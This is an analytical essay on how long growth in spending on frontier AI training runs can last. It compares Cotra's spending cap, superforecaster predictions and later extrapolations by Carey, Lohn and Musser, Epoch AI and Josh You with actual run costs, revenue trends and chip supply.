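Growth slows a second time when the price of compute reaches its floor. A dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and can never buy more than 10²⁴ FLOP. At Cotra's pace, that 2.5-million-fold improvement takes 53 years, so from about 2078 compute grows by only 3% a year. The largest run would be about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2042 and about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP in 2100. The 10⁴¹ FLOP that Cotra estimated for evolution therefore stays out of reach all century unless better algorithms make up the difference. Without the spending cap and the price floor, any amount of compute would eventually become affordable, including evolution's total.

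The abrupt slowdown in 2042 is a simplification. In Cotra's model, the doubling time starts at two years and lengthens gradually as spending approaches the cap. As an illustration, if the largest run's share of GDP followed a logistic curve from the same starting point, its growth rate would fall in proportion to how much of the cap it had reached. The run would cost half the cap in 2042 instead of all of it, and would take another seven years to reach 90%. Compute would be growing at about 1.6× a year in 2042, partway through a decline from 1.87× to 1.36×. The slowdown would therefore begin before 2042 and end well after it.

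The formula also shows which inputs matter. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the two-year doubling, except where it says otherwise.

| Change | Years from 2025 to the ceiling | Growth in compute afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 1.36× |
| Spending doubles every 2.5 years | 22 | 1.36× |
| Cap of 0.1% of GDP | 10 | 1.36× |
| Cap of 10% of GDP | 25 | 1.36× |
| 1% of world output, about four times as large | 22 | 1.36× |
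| Largest run costs $500 million in 2025 | 19 | 1.36× |
| GDP grows 10% a year | 22 | 1.45× |

Raising the cap a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10% of GDP, delays the date by less than fifteen years, and lengthening the doubling time by six months delays it by five years. The last column barely changes because growth after the ceiling depends on prices and the economy, not on the level of the cap.

### Objections to the cap

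Two projects are weak evidence for a universal limit. One took place during a world war and the other during a contest with the Soviet Union, and neither was expected to make money. A developer with a good chance of training a transformative model could expect enormous profits, which argues for a higher cap. If the developer doubts it will succeed, though, it has no reason to spend anything close to Apollo's share of GDP. Cotra's best defence is that the date when spending reaches the cap depends on the cap's logarithm. Raising the cap from 1% to 3% would therefore delay that date by only about three and a half years, and would not change the expected growth in compute afterwards.

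The 1% figure also leaves out the cost of buying the hardware, because Cotra priced compute by the hour, as a cloud company would. In the earlier example, a 100-day run cost about $52 million on a cluster that cost about $565 million. By the same ratio, a run costing 1% of GDP needs hardware worth around 11% of GDP. If the developer runs the cluster for nine months, the longest run that makes sense, the hardware is still worth between 4% and 5% of GDP, which is more than the whole Apollo program. The owner can recover most of that by using the chips for other work, but someone has to finance them first. A 1% cap on the cost of a run is therefore very loose, because a developer could run out of financing for clusters long before reaching it.

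It is also unclear why a share of GDP that a state once spent should limit a company. A company can't tax as a government can, so it has to persuade lenders and shareholders, but it also has no army or pensions to pay for and can put a much larger share of its resources into one project. Cotra thought these differences left a lot of room for a better estimate. One could estimate the value a transformative model would create and how much of it the developer would keep, then calculate how much a rational company of that size should invest. She guessed that companies would tend to spend less than that because they would have trouble raising the capital.

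The cap rests partly on precedents from governments, but her own figures for company finances also give it some support. In her model, 1% of American GDP would be about $370 billion by 2040, within the $100 billion to $500 billion that she thought a large technology company could borrow. The agreement is rough, and it depends on one company putting nearly everything it can raise into a single run.

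Since then, companies' combined capital expenditure on AI has reached almost 1% of world output in 2026. That is between 3% and 4% of American GDP, compared with an average of 0.9% for Apollo. This weakens the idea that only a state could mobilise that much money, but it doesn't show that one developer would spend 1% of GDP on one run, because the total covers many companies and all uses of the chips.

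The assumption of 3% growth is harder to defend. Cotra based it on the average growth of the American economy over the past few decades, but her report is about a technology that would by definition transform the economy. If AI raised growth substantially before that technology arrived, the cap would rise too. Participants in a forecasting tournament, described below, wrote that AI's effect on the economy might push the spending limit arbitrarily high.

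Assuming constant 3% growth is partly defensible because Cotra needed growth only for the years before anyone trains a transformative model, when AI's effect on the economy could still be modest. This defence holds if AI's effect on growth arrives suddenly. If weaker systems speed up growth a decade earlier, a constant 3% understates both the height of the ceiling and the growth in compute after spending reaches it. In the table, with growth of 10% a year from the start, spending reaches the ceiling about four and a half years later, and compute then grows 1.45× a year. For the ceiling to disappear, the economy would have to grow as fast as the training budget, by 41% a year.

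### The tournament's much lower forecasts

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast catastrophes and related trends. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests. Three questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each. One was about how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

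The median answer for 2024 was $35 million. Hadshar compared it with the median for 2050 and inferred a doubling time of 8.4 years, or about 9% growth a year. The forecasters were also more cautious about hardware, expecting prices to halve every 4.1 years.

With these inputs, budgets would take 167 years to reach the 1% cap, because they start low and grow slowly. Yet the forecast is far more pessimistic about compute than Cotra's. Spending growth of 1.09× and price improvement of 1.18× multiply to about 1.29× a year, so the tournament's median implied slower compute growth from the outset than Cotra expected after spending reached her ceiling. When Hadshar put the forecasters' numbers into the full model, the probability that transformative AI would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%. The median date moved from 2050 to about 2090, and the doubling time of spending contributed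 more to this shift than any other input.

The two forecasts differ so much because Cotra worked backwards from what a company could eventually afford, while most of the forecasters applied a modest multiplier to the cost of recent runs. Several noted that the largest runs had cost around $10 million for some years and that technology companies were cutting budgets. Others expected a shortage of text data to keep language models small, or thought that cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the growth in model size. One suggested that researchers had been spending to impress each other. Forecasters with higher estimates cited competition between rich companies and the chance of a national megaproject.

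The questions don't match Cotra's inputs exactly. The superforecasters predicted retail chip prices, whereas Cotra allowed for discounts to large buyers and for gains specific to machine learning. On the hardware question, many forecasters also relied on an outdated Wikipedia table and predicted prices for 2024 that were higher than those already available. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data.

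### How both forecasts compare with what happened

The tournament's spending forecast proved too low almost at once. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 for about $40 million, so a run as expensive as the median forecaster expected by the end of 2024 probably existed before the tournament closed in October 2022. GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025 after several months of training, most of which must have taken place in 2024. It cost about $390 million, eleven times the median forecast and more than five times the $70 million upper end of the forecasters' 90% range.

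The forecast for 2050 failed almost as quickly. If the cost doubles every 8.4 years from $35 million, it reaches about $300 million in 2050. Grok 4 exceeded that in July 2025, at a cost of about $500 million.

Cotra came much closer. The table sets the inputs beside the estimates for Grok 4, and the growth rates beside the recent record.

| | Cotra (2020) | Tournament median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
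| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (end of 2024) | About $500 million (July 2025) |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | About 1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Compute of the largest run | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Yearly growth in spending from then on | 1.41× | 1.09× | About 3× (2023 to 2025) |
| Yearly growth in FLOP per dollar | 1.32× | 1.18× | About 1.4× |

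Cotra's compute forecast, made five years ahead, was within 25% of the estimate for Grok 4 because two errors cancelled out. The run cost half as much as she expected, and each dollar bought about two and a half times as much compute as she expected.

Cotra's forecast was also somewhat lucky in its timing. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. But GPT-3 in 2020 and PaLM in 2022, the largest released language models of their time, each cost no more than about $3 million. Secret runs could have been larger, as she suspected, but no evidence of any has come out. Spending seems to have grown at first more slowly than she expected and then much faster, ending up near her projected path in 2025.

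Cotra's later corrections were less successful. In 2022, she raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar in 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. She reasoned that the A100 offered two to three times the value of the chip she had used, that big companies paid a half to a third of the listed price, and that utilisation had improved from about a third to a half. Together, these changes give a factor of roughly nine. Combined with her original forecast of $1 billion, the new estimate implied that the largest run of 2025 would be almost eight times the size of Grok 4. After technology shares fell, she also became slightly less confident of a billion-dollar run by 2025, and she seems to have been right about that.

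Hadshar reached the opposite conclusion about the price correction, arguing that Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar was already outside the tournament's 90% range by 2023 and that Cotra's 2022 figure was bound to be the more accurate. The conclusions differ because they rest on different measures of price. Epoch AI's estimate was for the best chip on sale, and a real run gets less compute per dollar. A model of what developers can afford should be compared with the cost of a real run, and by that standard the 2020 forecast was more accurate than the revision.

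Alexander returned to the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and called Cotra's forecasts of spending and prices "pretty close". Drawing on an analysis by John Crox, he compared the yearly growth factors in her model and in a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's data. The data showed training compute growing 3.6× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0×, so effective compute grew 10.7× a year. Alexander attributed most of the gap between forecast and outcome to algorithms, which improved far faster than Cotra expected, and a smaller part to training runs getting longer, which she left out.

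How accurate Cotra's spending forecast looks depends on whether longer runs count as spending. Alexander's 3.6× is also the product of Epoch AI's trends in chip speed, number of chips and length of runs. If his comparison rests on those trends, he is measuring spending by the number of chips. Cotra's 1.41× for spending is then fairly close to the 1.69× for the number of chips, and her 1.32× for prices is close to the 1.41× for chip speed. Her spending forecast looks much less accurate in dollars, which include the cost of longer runs, because costs have grown by 2.4× to 3.5× a year. Over five years, growth of 1.41× a year multiplies a budget by less than six, while growth of 3× a year multiplies it by more than 240.

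It is also an odd period in which to test Cotra's two-year doubling, which she forecast for 2025 to 2040. For 2020 to 2025, she expected spending to quadruple every year. The fair test for that earlier period is the level she predicted for 2025, and that prediction held up. Nobody can yet say much about the later period, because Grok 4 is the most recent run with a published cost.

Alexander also writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, but Cotra's inputs give about 2.4× (1.41 × 1.32 × 1.3) if algorithms improve by 30% a year, as he says she assumed. He may have used 3.6× by mistake, since it is his figure for the actual growth in training compute. Correcting it makes the forecast look worse, because the gap is then between 2.4× and 10.7×.

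The part of Cotra's model that matters most for the ceiling is thus the least tested. When nobody was known to have spent even a hundredth as much, she correctly predicted that a company would spend about a billion dollars on a run by the middle of the decade. But she expected budgets to grow more slowly after that and not reach 1% of GDP until the 2040s. If companies keep increasing their budgets at close to the recent pace, g in the formula is far larger than 1.41 and they will reach the same ceiling much sooner.

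## The view that spending growth ends within a few years

A training budget that triples every year grows a thousandfold in a little over six years. At that pace it would reach most ceilings soon, and a higher ceiling would delay this only briefly. By the formula in the previous section, a ceiling ten times as high adds ln 10 ÷ (ln g − ln h) years, where g is the yearly growth factor of the budget and h that of the economy. If the economy grows 3% a year, the delay is 2.7 years when training costs grow 2.4× a year and 1.9 years when they grow 3.5×.

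People who disagree fourfold about what share of GDP a developer could spend on one run should therefore still agree to within about a year and a half on the latest date at which growth can end. This holds only if they agree on the growth rate. The argument's weakness is that it assumes growth keeps its pace until that date. Budget growth may slow earlier for some other reason, which would make the date later.

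### Forecasts from the fastest trend

The argument first appeared as a reply to OpenAI's finding that training compute was growing about tenfold a year. In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), Ryan Carey, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, asked how long anyone could pay for this growth. He used a doubling time of 3.5 months and assumed that the price of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

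Carey started from a cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including the experiments before the final run. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said that the hardware cost up to $35 million, but other projects used it too. At Google's public prices, the final run would also have cost $35 million, and Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was a tenth of that.

For the ceiling, Carey took 1% of American GDP, or $200 billion, for the government, and $20 billion for a company, which was roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. A company could then keep up with the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years, until 2022 or early 2023, and the government for 5 to 6 years, until 2023 or 2024. If specialised chips made computation a thousand times cheaper than the usual trend, that would add three or four years. Beyond about a decade, the economy itself would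 have to grow tenfold a year. (A footnote confuses years per tenfold rise with tenfold rises per year. Correcting it brings the government's dates forward by four to six months.)

Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI had been less worried about cost. The largest runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. Companies also owned many chips for running finished models, which they could switch to training. Amodei and Hernandez expected cost to limit the trend eventually but thought it could last several more years. Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, told a congressional committee that he expected it to last five more. Carey called that prediction bold because, by his calculations, no company could have kept up with the trend for that long.

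Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Carey's, concluded more generally in AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that if computing power had been growing faster than people realised, they had overestimated both how long its growth could last and how much progress each increase in compute produced.

In March 2019, the forum post *On AI and Compute* estimated that companies the size of Google and Amazon could sustain the growth in spending for about two and a half more years. It calculated that the trend implied a project costing around $700 million in late 2019, but acknowledged that the trend might already have broken. It had, as GPT-3, released in May 2020, cost about $2 million.

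In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, extended the same trend anyway. They assumed that compute would double every 3.4 months and that prices would stay constant. To avoid overstating the cost of a run, they used what Google charged for its TPUs and assumed the chips always ran at full speed.

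On these assumptions, the largest run would cost $450 million by the end of 2021. It would pass the $13 billion cost of finding the Higgs boson in May 2023 and the Apollo programme's yearly share of GDP, about $450 billion in present terms, in October 2024. In June 2026 it would cost more than the entire American GDP. Falling prices would delay that only to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, or to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend had to break within two to three years and might have done so already.

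They take Apollo to have cost 2.2% of GDP a year at present scale, whereas Carey puts NASA's spending at about 0.5%. If spending grows elevenfold a year, this difference shifts the projected end of that growth by about seven months.

Money was one of three limits they identified. They calculated that by December 2025 a training run on the trend would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If there were ten times as many chips as they had counted, the trend would reach that point one year later. They also thought that data congestion between chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter language model from 2021, ran on 4,480 chips, with a single copy spread across 280 of them, and some experts doubted that developers could spread the work across many more.

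### Forecasts from slower trends

The same year, Sevilla and colleagues showed that the earlier estimate of the trend was too steep. For a separate group of very large models from 2015 onwards, they found an even longer doubling time of ten months, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI then repeated Carey's calculation with a six-month doubling. They asked when growth would slow to the rate of Moore's law, the observation that a chip's computing power doubles about every two years. Before deep learning, training compute had doubled about every 20 months, or 1.5× a year, and they assumed growth would return to that rate.

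They considered three cases. If compute gets ten times cheaper every 12 years, the fast trend lasts about 8 more years, until 2030. If that takes 7 years and specialised chips help somewhat, the trend lasts 12 more years. If it takes 4 years and specialised chips help more, the trend lasts 18 more years. They gave these cases weights of 75%, 20% and 5%, based on their best guesses.

The simulation by Besiroglu and colleagues changes gradually from one growth rate to the other. The median run uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 5 × 10²⁸ in 2030, an increase of about 3.6× a year. Growth slows to 2.4× a year in the 2030s and 1.9× in the 2040s, still faster than Moore's law. The researchers called these results projections, not predictions, and doubted the final growth rate because they thought Moore's law might break down in the coming decades. In that case, they thought, compute would take well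 over 20 months to double once budgets grew only as fast as the economy.

In a 2023 report for Epoch AI, Ben Cottier estimated when the most expensive run would cost $233 billion, 1% of American GDP in 2021. He used the same kind of formula as in the previous section, but held the ceiling fixed in real terms and counted in orders of magnitude (OOM).

He started from Minerva, a Google language model from June 2022, with a training cost of $3.27 million. Across 124 notable systems released since 2009, costs had grown by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3.1×. At that rate, they would reach the ceiling in 2032. The calculation is 2022.5 + (11.37 − 6.51) ÷ 0.49, where 11.37 and 6.51 are the base-10 logarithms of the ceiling and the starting cost. Among the 25 largest systems since late 2015, costs had grown by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.6×, and at that rate they would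 reach the ceiling in 2047.

The fifteen-year gap came largely from which models were in the data. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were so expensive for 2017 that later large systems seemed inexpensive by comparison, and AlphaGo Zero's cost record, an estimated $1.5 million, stood for about four years. Cottier pointed out that the slow trend couldn't last, because if it did, the average system would soon cost more than the largest ones. The fast trend had a problem too, because it described the average notable system and he was applying it to the most expensive ones.

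His estimates were closer to the slow trend. From his own reading of the evidence, he estimated a cost of $200 million in 2025 and growth of 0.3 OOM a year, which gives a date of 2036. His all-things-considered forecast was a cost of $380 million, growth of 0.2 OOM a year and a date of 2040 (90% interval: 2033 to 2062). He considered the slow trend consistent with the views of Cotra and of Lohn and Musser, who all expected spending growth to slow in the 2020s.

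| Forecast | Starting cost | Yearly growth in cost | Ceiling | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, company | $10 million (2018) | 5× to 8× | $20 billion | 2022 to early 2023 |
| Carey, government | $10 million (2018) | 5× to 8× | $200 billion | 2023 to 2024 |
| Lohn and Musser | $450 million (end of 2021) | 11.5× | American GDP | June 2026 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Not stated | Compute grows 4× | Growth falls back towards Moore's law | About 2030, 2034 or 2040 |
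| Cottier, all notable systems | $3.27 million (2022) | 3.1× | $233 billion | 2032 |
| Cottier, large systems | $3.27 million (2022) | 1.6× | $233 billion | 2047 |
| Cottier, best guess | $380 million (2025) | 1.6× | $233 billion | 2040 |

### Why the early dates failed

Carey and CSET were right that elevenfold growth could not continue. But it ended around 2018, when the largest runs cost a few million dollars and the proposed ceilings were thousands of times higher, so a lack of money did not stop it. Lohn and Musser expected another slowdown in the years to 2025, but it did not happen. Costs grew about 3× a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

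Most of Carey's error came from the growth rate he assumed. If he had used 2.4× a year and changed nothing else, his projection for a government's run would have reached $200 billion in late 2029, about six years later than he thought. Also replacing his $10 million starting cost with Cottier's $1.5 million for AlphaGo Zero's final run adds only two more years.

Lohn and Musser made the same error about growth, and it also inflated their starting cost. They took their $450 million from the trend line rather than from a real run. They noted that GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute the trend line implied, and concluded that a slowdown may have begun. That was reasonable, but the gap was also a reason to fit a new line to the models that existed. By July 2025, their line had reached about $2.5 trillion, roughly five thousand times the cost of Grok 4.

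Their two other limits did not constrain training runs either. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 on at least 40,000 chips, about nine times as many as Megatron-Turing NLG used, and each chip was much faster. Training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, which together could have done the run in about half a day.

The later forecasts erred in the other direction. Grok 4 used about six times the compute that Besiroglu and colleagues forecast for the median run in 2025, and more than three times the top of their range. Cottier's forecast of $380 million for 2025 was very close to the cost estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. His growth rate of 1.6× a year applies only from 2025, so it has barely been tested, but it is about half the rate at which costs had been rising since GPT-4.

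Even his fast extrapolation started too low. When he published, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 at about twelve times the cost of Minerva, but outsiders didn't know that. Starting from GPT-4 and keeping his growth rate of 0.49 OOM a year moves the date from 2032 to the end of 2030.

No forecast of the spending ceiling has yet been shown to be wrong. Grok 4 cost about a fortieth of Carey's $20 billion limit for a company and a four-hundredth of his limit for a government. But his company limit looks too low now that OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, though that sum also covers research and serving customers.

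### The date on measured growth

The same formula with current inputs gives dates that are still ahead but not far off. The starting point is Grok 4, at about $0.5 billion in July 2025, and an American GDP of about $30 trillion that grows 3% a year. For a cap of 1%:

T = ln (300 ÷ 0.5) ÷ (ln 2.4 − ln 1.03) = 6.40 ÷ 0.846 ≈ 7.6 years

At the newer rate of 3.5× a year, the denominator is 1.223 and the answer is 5.2 years.

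| Cap on one run, as a share of GDP | Costs grow 2.4× a year | Costs grow 3.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.8 years (spring 2030) | 3.3 years (autumn 2028) |
| 1% | 7.6 years (early 2033) | 5.2 years (autumn 2030) |
| 10% | 10.3 years (autumn 2035) | 7.1 years (summer 2032) |

The dates in the table span seven years, although the caps differ by a factor of 100. An error in the starting cost matters even less. If an undisclosed run in July 2025 cost three times as much as Grok 4, spending would reach each cap about a year earlier.

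It is harder to say whether costs are still growing at either rate. At 2.4× to 3.5× a year, the most expensive run of July 2026 would have cost between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost from Epoch AI's database up to that month, and the record is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, though the lack of recent disclosures may explain this. Even if costs did stop growing for a year, every date in the table would be only about a year later.

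If spending grows more slowly, the run that reaches the spending ceiling is also larger, because chips have had longer to improve. If FLOP per dollar rises 1.4× a year, a run costing 1% of GDP would use about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2030 and about 5 × 10³⁰ in 2033. The argument is about how long fast growth lasts, and it doesn't imply that reaching the ceiling sooner leads to a larger run.

A run at the 1% cap in 2030 would cost about $350 billion. By the ratio given earlier for a nine-month run, its hardware would be worth around $1.5 trillion, well above what companies worldwide were spending on all AI chips and data centres in 2026. So the formula can set the ceiling so high that one developer would need more chips than the world is on course to make.

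### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

Josh You of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the leading developers' computing capacity has grown faster than the supply of chips, and that this was possible only because they started with a small share of that supply. Josh You estimates that OpenAI had access to about 100,000 H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100) at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's total tripled in 2025.

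The estimate for OpenAI is more certain than the world total because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The world total depends on how long chips take to install after they are sold. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and if it is two quarters, about 12 million were. OpenAI's share was therefore 10% to 15%. Anthropic probably had more than a million H100-equivalents, which brings the two leaders' combined share to 15% to 20%.

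You then supposes that they start from 20% and keep quadrupling while the world's total keeps tripling:

share after n years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ⁿ

They have 27% of the world's AI compute after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three and 63% after four, and they pass 80% just before the end of the fifth year. Seven months after that they would have all of it. If four or five developers grow at this speed together, they reach that limit sooner, because the five largest already had somewhat under half of the world's AI compute.

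From then on, a developer can quadruple its compute each year only if the world's total compute also quadruples, which requires the combined computing capacity of new chips to quadruple each year too. Companies' spending on chips can grow more slowly, because each dollar buys more capacity every year. The Epoch AI dashboard puts that improvement at 1.49× a year, so capital expenditure would have to grow by 4 ÷ 1.49, or about 2.7× a year. You uses a slower improvement of about 30% a year, which would require spending to grow 3.1× a year. If capital expenditure is $1 trillion in 2027, as he supposes, growth of 2.7× a year would bring it to $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of American GDP. He thinks this could happen only if AI sharply accelerated economic growth.

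The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year. Even with chips improving 1.49× a year, that yields only about 2.5× as much new capacity each year. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and You found the same 2.5× growth in chip sales since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since then, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

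This shortens You's timetable. If sales of new capacity grow 2.5× a year, growth in the installed total falls from 3× towards 2.5×. Two companies that start with 20% of the total at the end of 2025 and keep quadrupling each year then reach 80% in a little over three years, early in 2029. Growth in the companies' spending has not clearly slowed. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that compute spending was growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, although part of the increase went on higher rental prices.

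You's ceiling is firmer than Carey's or Cotra's because nobody can use more than 100% of the world's chips, and that limit doesn't depend on what Apollo cost. His growth rates are less well supported, since he has only three year-end figures for OpenAI, which he says are too few for stable trend lines. Early forecasters relied on a trend with far more data behind it and were still wrong. His calculation is less sensitive to these rates than it looks, because slower growth at the leading companies is itself the outcome he predicts. The companies can slow down, come to dominate the industry, or do both.

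The room for growth may also be smaller than the share suggests. Cloud companies have committed much of their capacity under long contracts, so a leading developer often has to buy out another user. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its computation in 2025.

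However, You counts all of a company's compute, and a training run uses only part of it. Final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a developer with a fixed number of chips could still make its largest run several times bigger by running fewer experiments or serving fewer customers. Growth in the largest runs could therefore slow a few years later than growth in the company's total compute.

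You expects a slowdown in any of these cases, rather than a sudden stop in 2029. Companies can keep training new models with the compute they have, and chips will keep improving. The stock of chips also grows when spending is flat, because new chips add to the old ones. If the world's capacity had been growing 2.5× a year and capital expenditure then stopped rising, capacity would still grow about 1.9× in the first year and 1.7× in the second, as long as chips kept improving at their recent pace and companies switched off few old ones.

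## The view that AI revenue and growth raise the ceiling

Josh You forecasts a slowdown unless AI sharply accelerates economic growth. Some economists and AI researchers take that possibility seriously enough to model it. They think a ceiling based on today's economy, or on the cost of the Apollo program, leaves out the money that AI itself will bring in.

The argument has three steps, each of which assumes a larger economic effect from AI than the last. First, a generation of models earns revenue, which the developer spends on the next generation or uses to attract investors. Second, if AI later does a large share of paid work, a rational training budget depends on the wages AI replaces, not on the cost of past megaprojects. Third, if AI speeds up economic growth, any spending limit that is a share of GDP rises faster.

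### What the developers earn

The evidence is best for the first step. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In the table, OpenAI's figures for the start of 2025 and 2026 are the combined total minus Anthropic's share.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | | | $2.1 billion |
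| Start of 2025 | $5.5 billion | $1 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | $21 billion | $9 billion | $30 billion |
| August 2026 | Over $40 billion | $65 billion (end of July) | $105 billion |

Combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5× by August 2026. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year. Growth may have slowed a little in 2026, since the total nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. The dates and amounts are too rough to be sure.

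Some of these figures come from the companies. OpenAI's finance chief said that its run rate passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue and usage grew about 80-fold on an annualised basis in the first quarter of 2026, the French site Clubic reported in May. That fits You and Bye's estimate that revenue more than tripled in the quarter, because tripling every quarter for a year gives 81-fold growth. The $65 billion figure for Anthropic is less well supported, as Reuters attributed it in August to a single unnamed source. The $40 billion figure for OpenAI also appeared in press reports that month.

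The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys access through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full price and OpenAI records only its own share, so Anthropic's revenue looks larger by comparison.

*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger, 2025) collects older revenue figures for calendar years, which are lower than run rates when revenue is rising. OpenAI reported $3.7 billion for 2024, and estimates for Anthropic that year ranged from $200 million to $1 billion. Anthropic projected $12 billion for 2027, or up to $34.5 billion if things went well. Its reported run rate in July 2026 was nearly twice the higher figure.

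### What size of run a given revenue supports

The link between revenue and the largest run is a multiplication:

cost of the run = yearly revenue × share of revenue spent on it

On the figures given earlier, OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $0.5 billion in total, or 14% of its revenue, so it is generous to assume that a company would spend 20% of revenue on a single run. At 20%, Anthropic's reported revenue of $65 billion would support a $13 billion run, and a $100 billion run would need revenue of $500 billion.

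The table shows when a developer starting from $65 billion in revenue at the end of July 2026 would have enough revenue for a $100 billion run. Tripling each year is close to the recent pace. In 2025, OpenAI projected that its own revenue would grow 1.5× a year, according to Heninger.

| Share spent on the run | Run that $65 billion supports | Revenue needed for a $100 billion run | Date if revenue triples yearly | Date at 1.5× a year |
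|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.5 billion | $1 trillion | Early 2029 | Spring 2033 |
| 20% | $13 billion | $500 billion | Mid-2028 | Summer 2031 |
| 40% | $26 billion | $250 billion | Autumn 2027 | Late 2029 |

If the cost of the largest run grows 2.4× to 3.5× a year from Grok 4's, it would reach $100 billion between late 2029 and mid-2031. If revenue keeps tripling each year, 10% or more of it would cover a $100 billion run before the trend reaches that cost. If revenue grows 1.5× a year, 20% of it would barely cover such a run by mid-2031, when the slower trend reaches $100 billion.

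The developer also needs the hardware before it can earn anything from the model. By the ratio given earlier, the cluster for a nine-month, $100 billion run would be worth $400 billion to $500 billion. Investors can cover the shortfall if they believe revenue will grow. A company that expects its revenue to triple by next year can spend 60% of this year's revenue on a run, expecting that to equal 20% of next year's. If revenue stays flat instead, the run will have used 60% of next year's revenue, three times the planned share.

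### Wages as the measure of a sensible budget

The second step bases the ceiling on the value of the work AI could do instead of on past projects. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) puts world GDP at about $100 trillion, with roughly half going to workers. AI that could readily take over a fifth of cognitive work would then add about $10 trillion a year to output. A $300 billion cap on one training run looks arbitrary by comparison.

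The cap of 1% of American GDP looks less arbitrary once we count only the share of the value that one developer keeps. If a developer keeps 10% of the $10 trillion and spends 20% of that on its largest run, the budget is $200 billion. To exceed the cap while still spending 20%, it would have to keep over 15% of the value. So the wage argument can support a budget above the cap, but only for a developer with a lot of market power, and only after AI does work worth about a hundred times what OpenAI and Anthropic now earn together.

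Wages also overstate what customers will keep paying once AI can do the work, because they reflect its price when only people can do it. Davidson points out that the share of GDP spent on automated tasks tends to shrink after automation, even though total output grows by the full amount.

### When the economy itself speeds up

The third step comes from growth theory. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) models output in the industrial economy as Y = A × F(K, L), where A is technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. Companies can build more capital, but nobody can quickly produce more workers, so labour limits growth. If AI and robots can do everything people do, the function becomes Y = A × F(K, L + M), where M is the number of machines that stand in for workers. Because companies can build these machines too, no fixed factor holds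 output back, and growth speeds up.

Much faster economic growth would delay the ceiling by only about one to three years. With the previous section's inputs and a cap of 1% of American GDP, raising economic growth from 3% to 30% a year moves the date from 7.6 to 10.4 years after July 2025 if training costs grow 2.4× a year, and from 5.2 to 6.5 years if they grow 3.5×. To remove the ceiling altogether, the economy would have to grow as fast as training costs, which is 140% a year in the first case and 250% in the second. Faster economic growth makes more difference once the budget has reached the ceiling.

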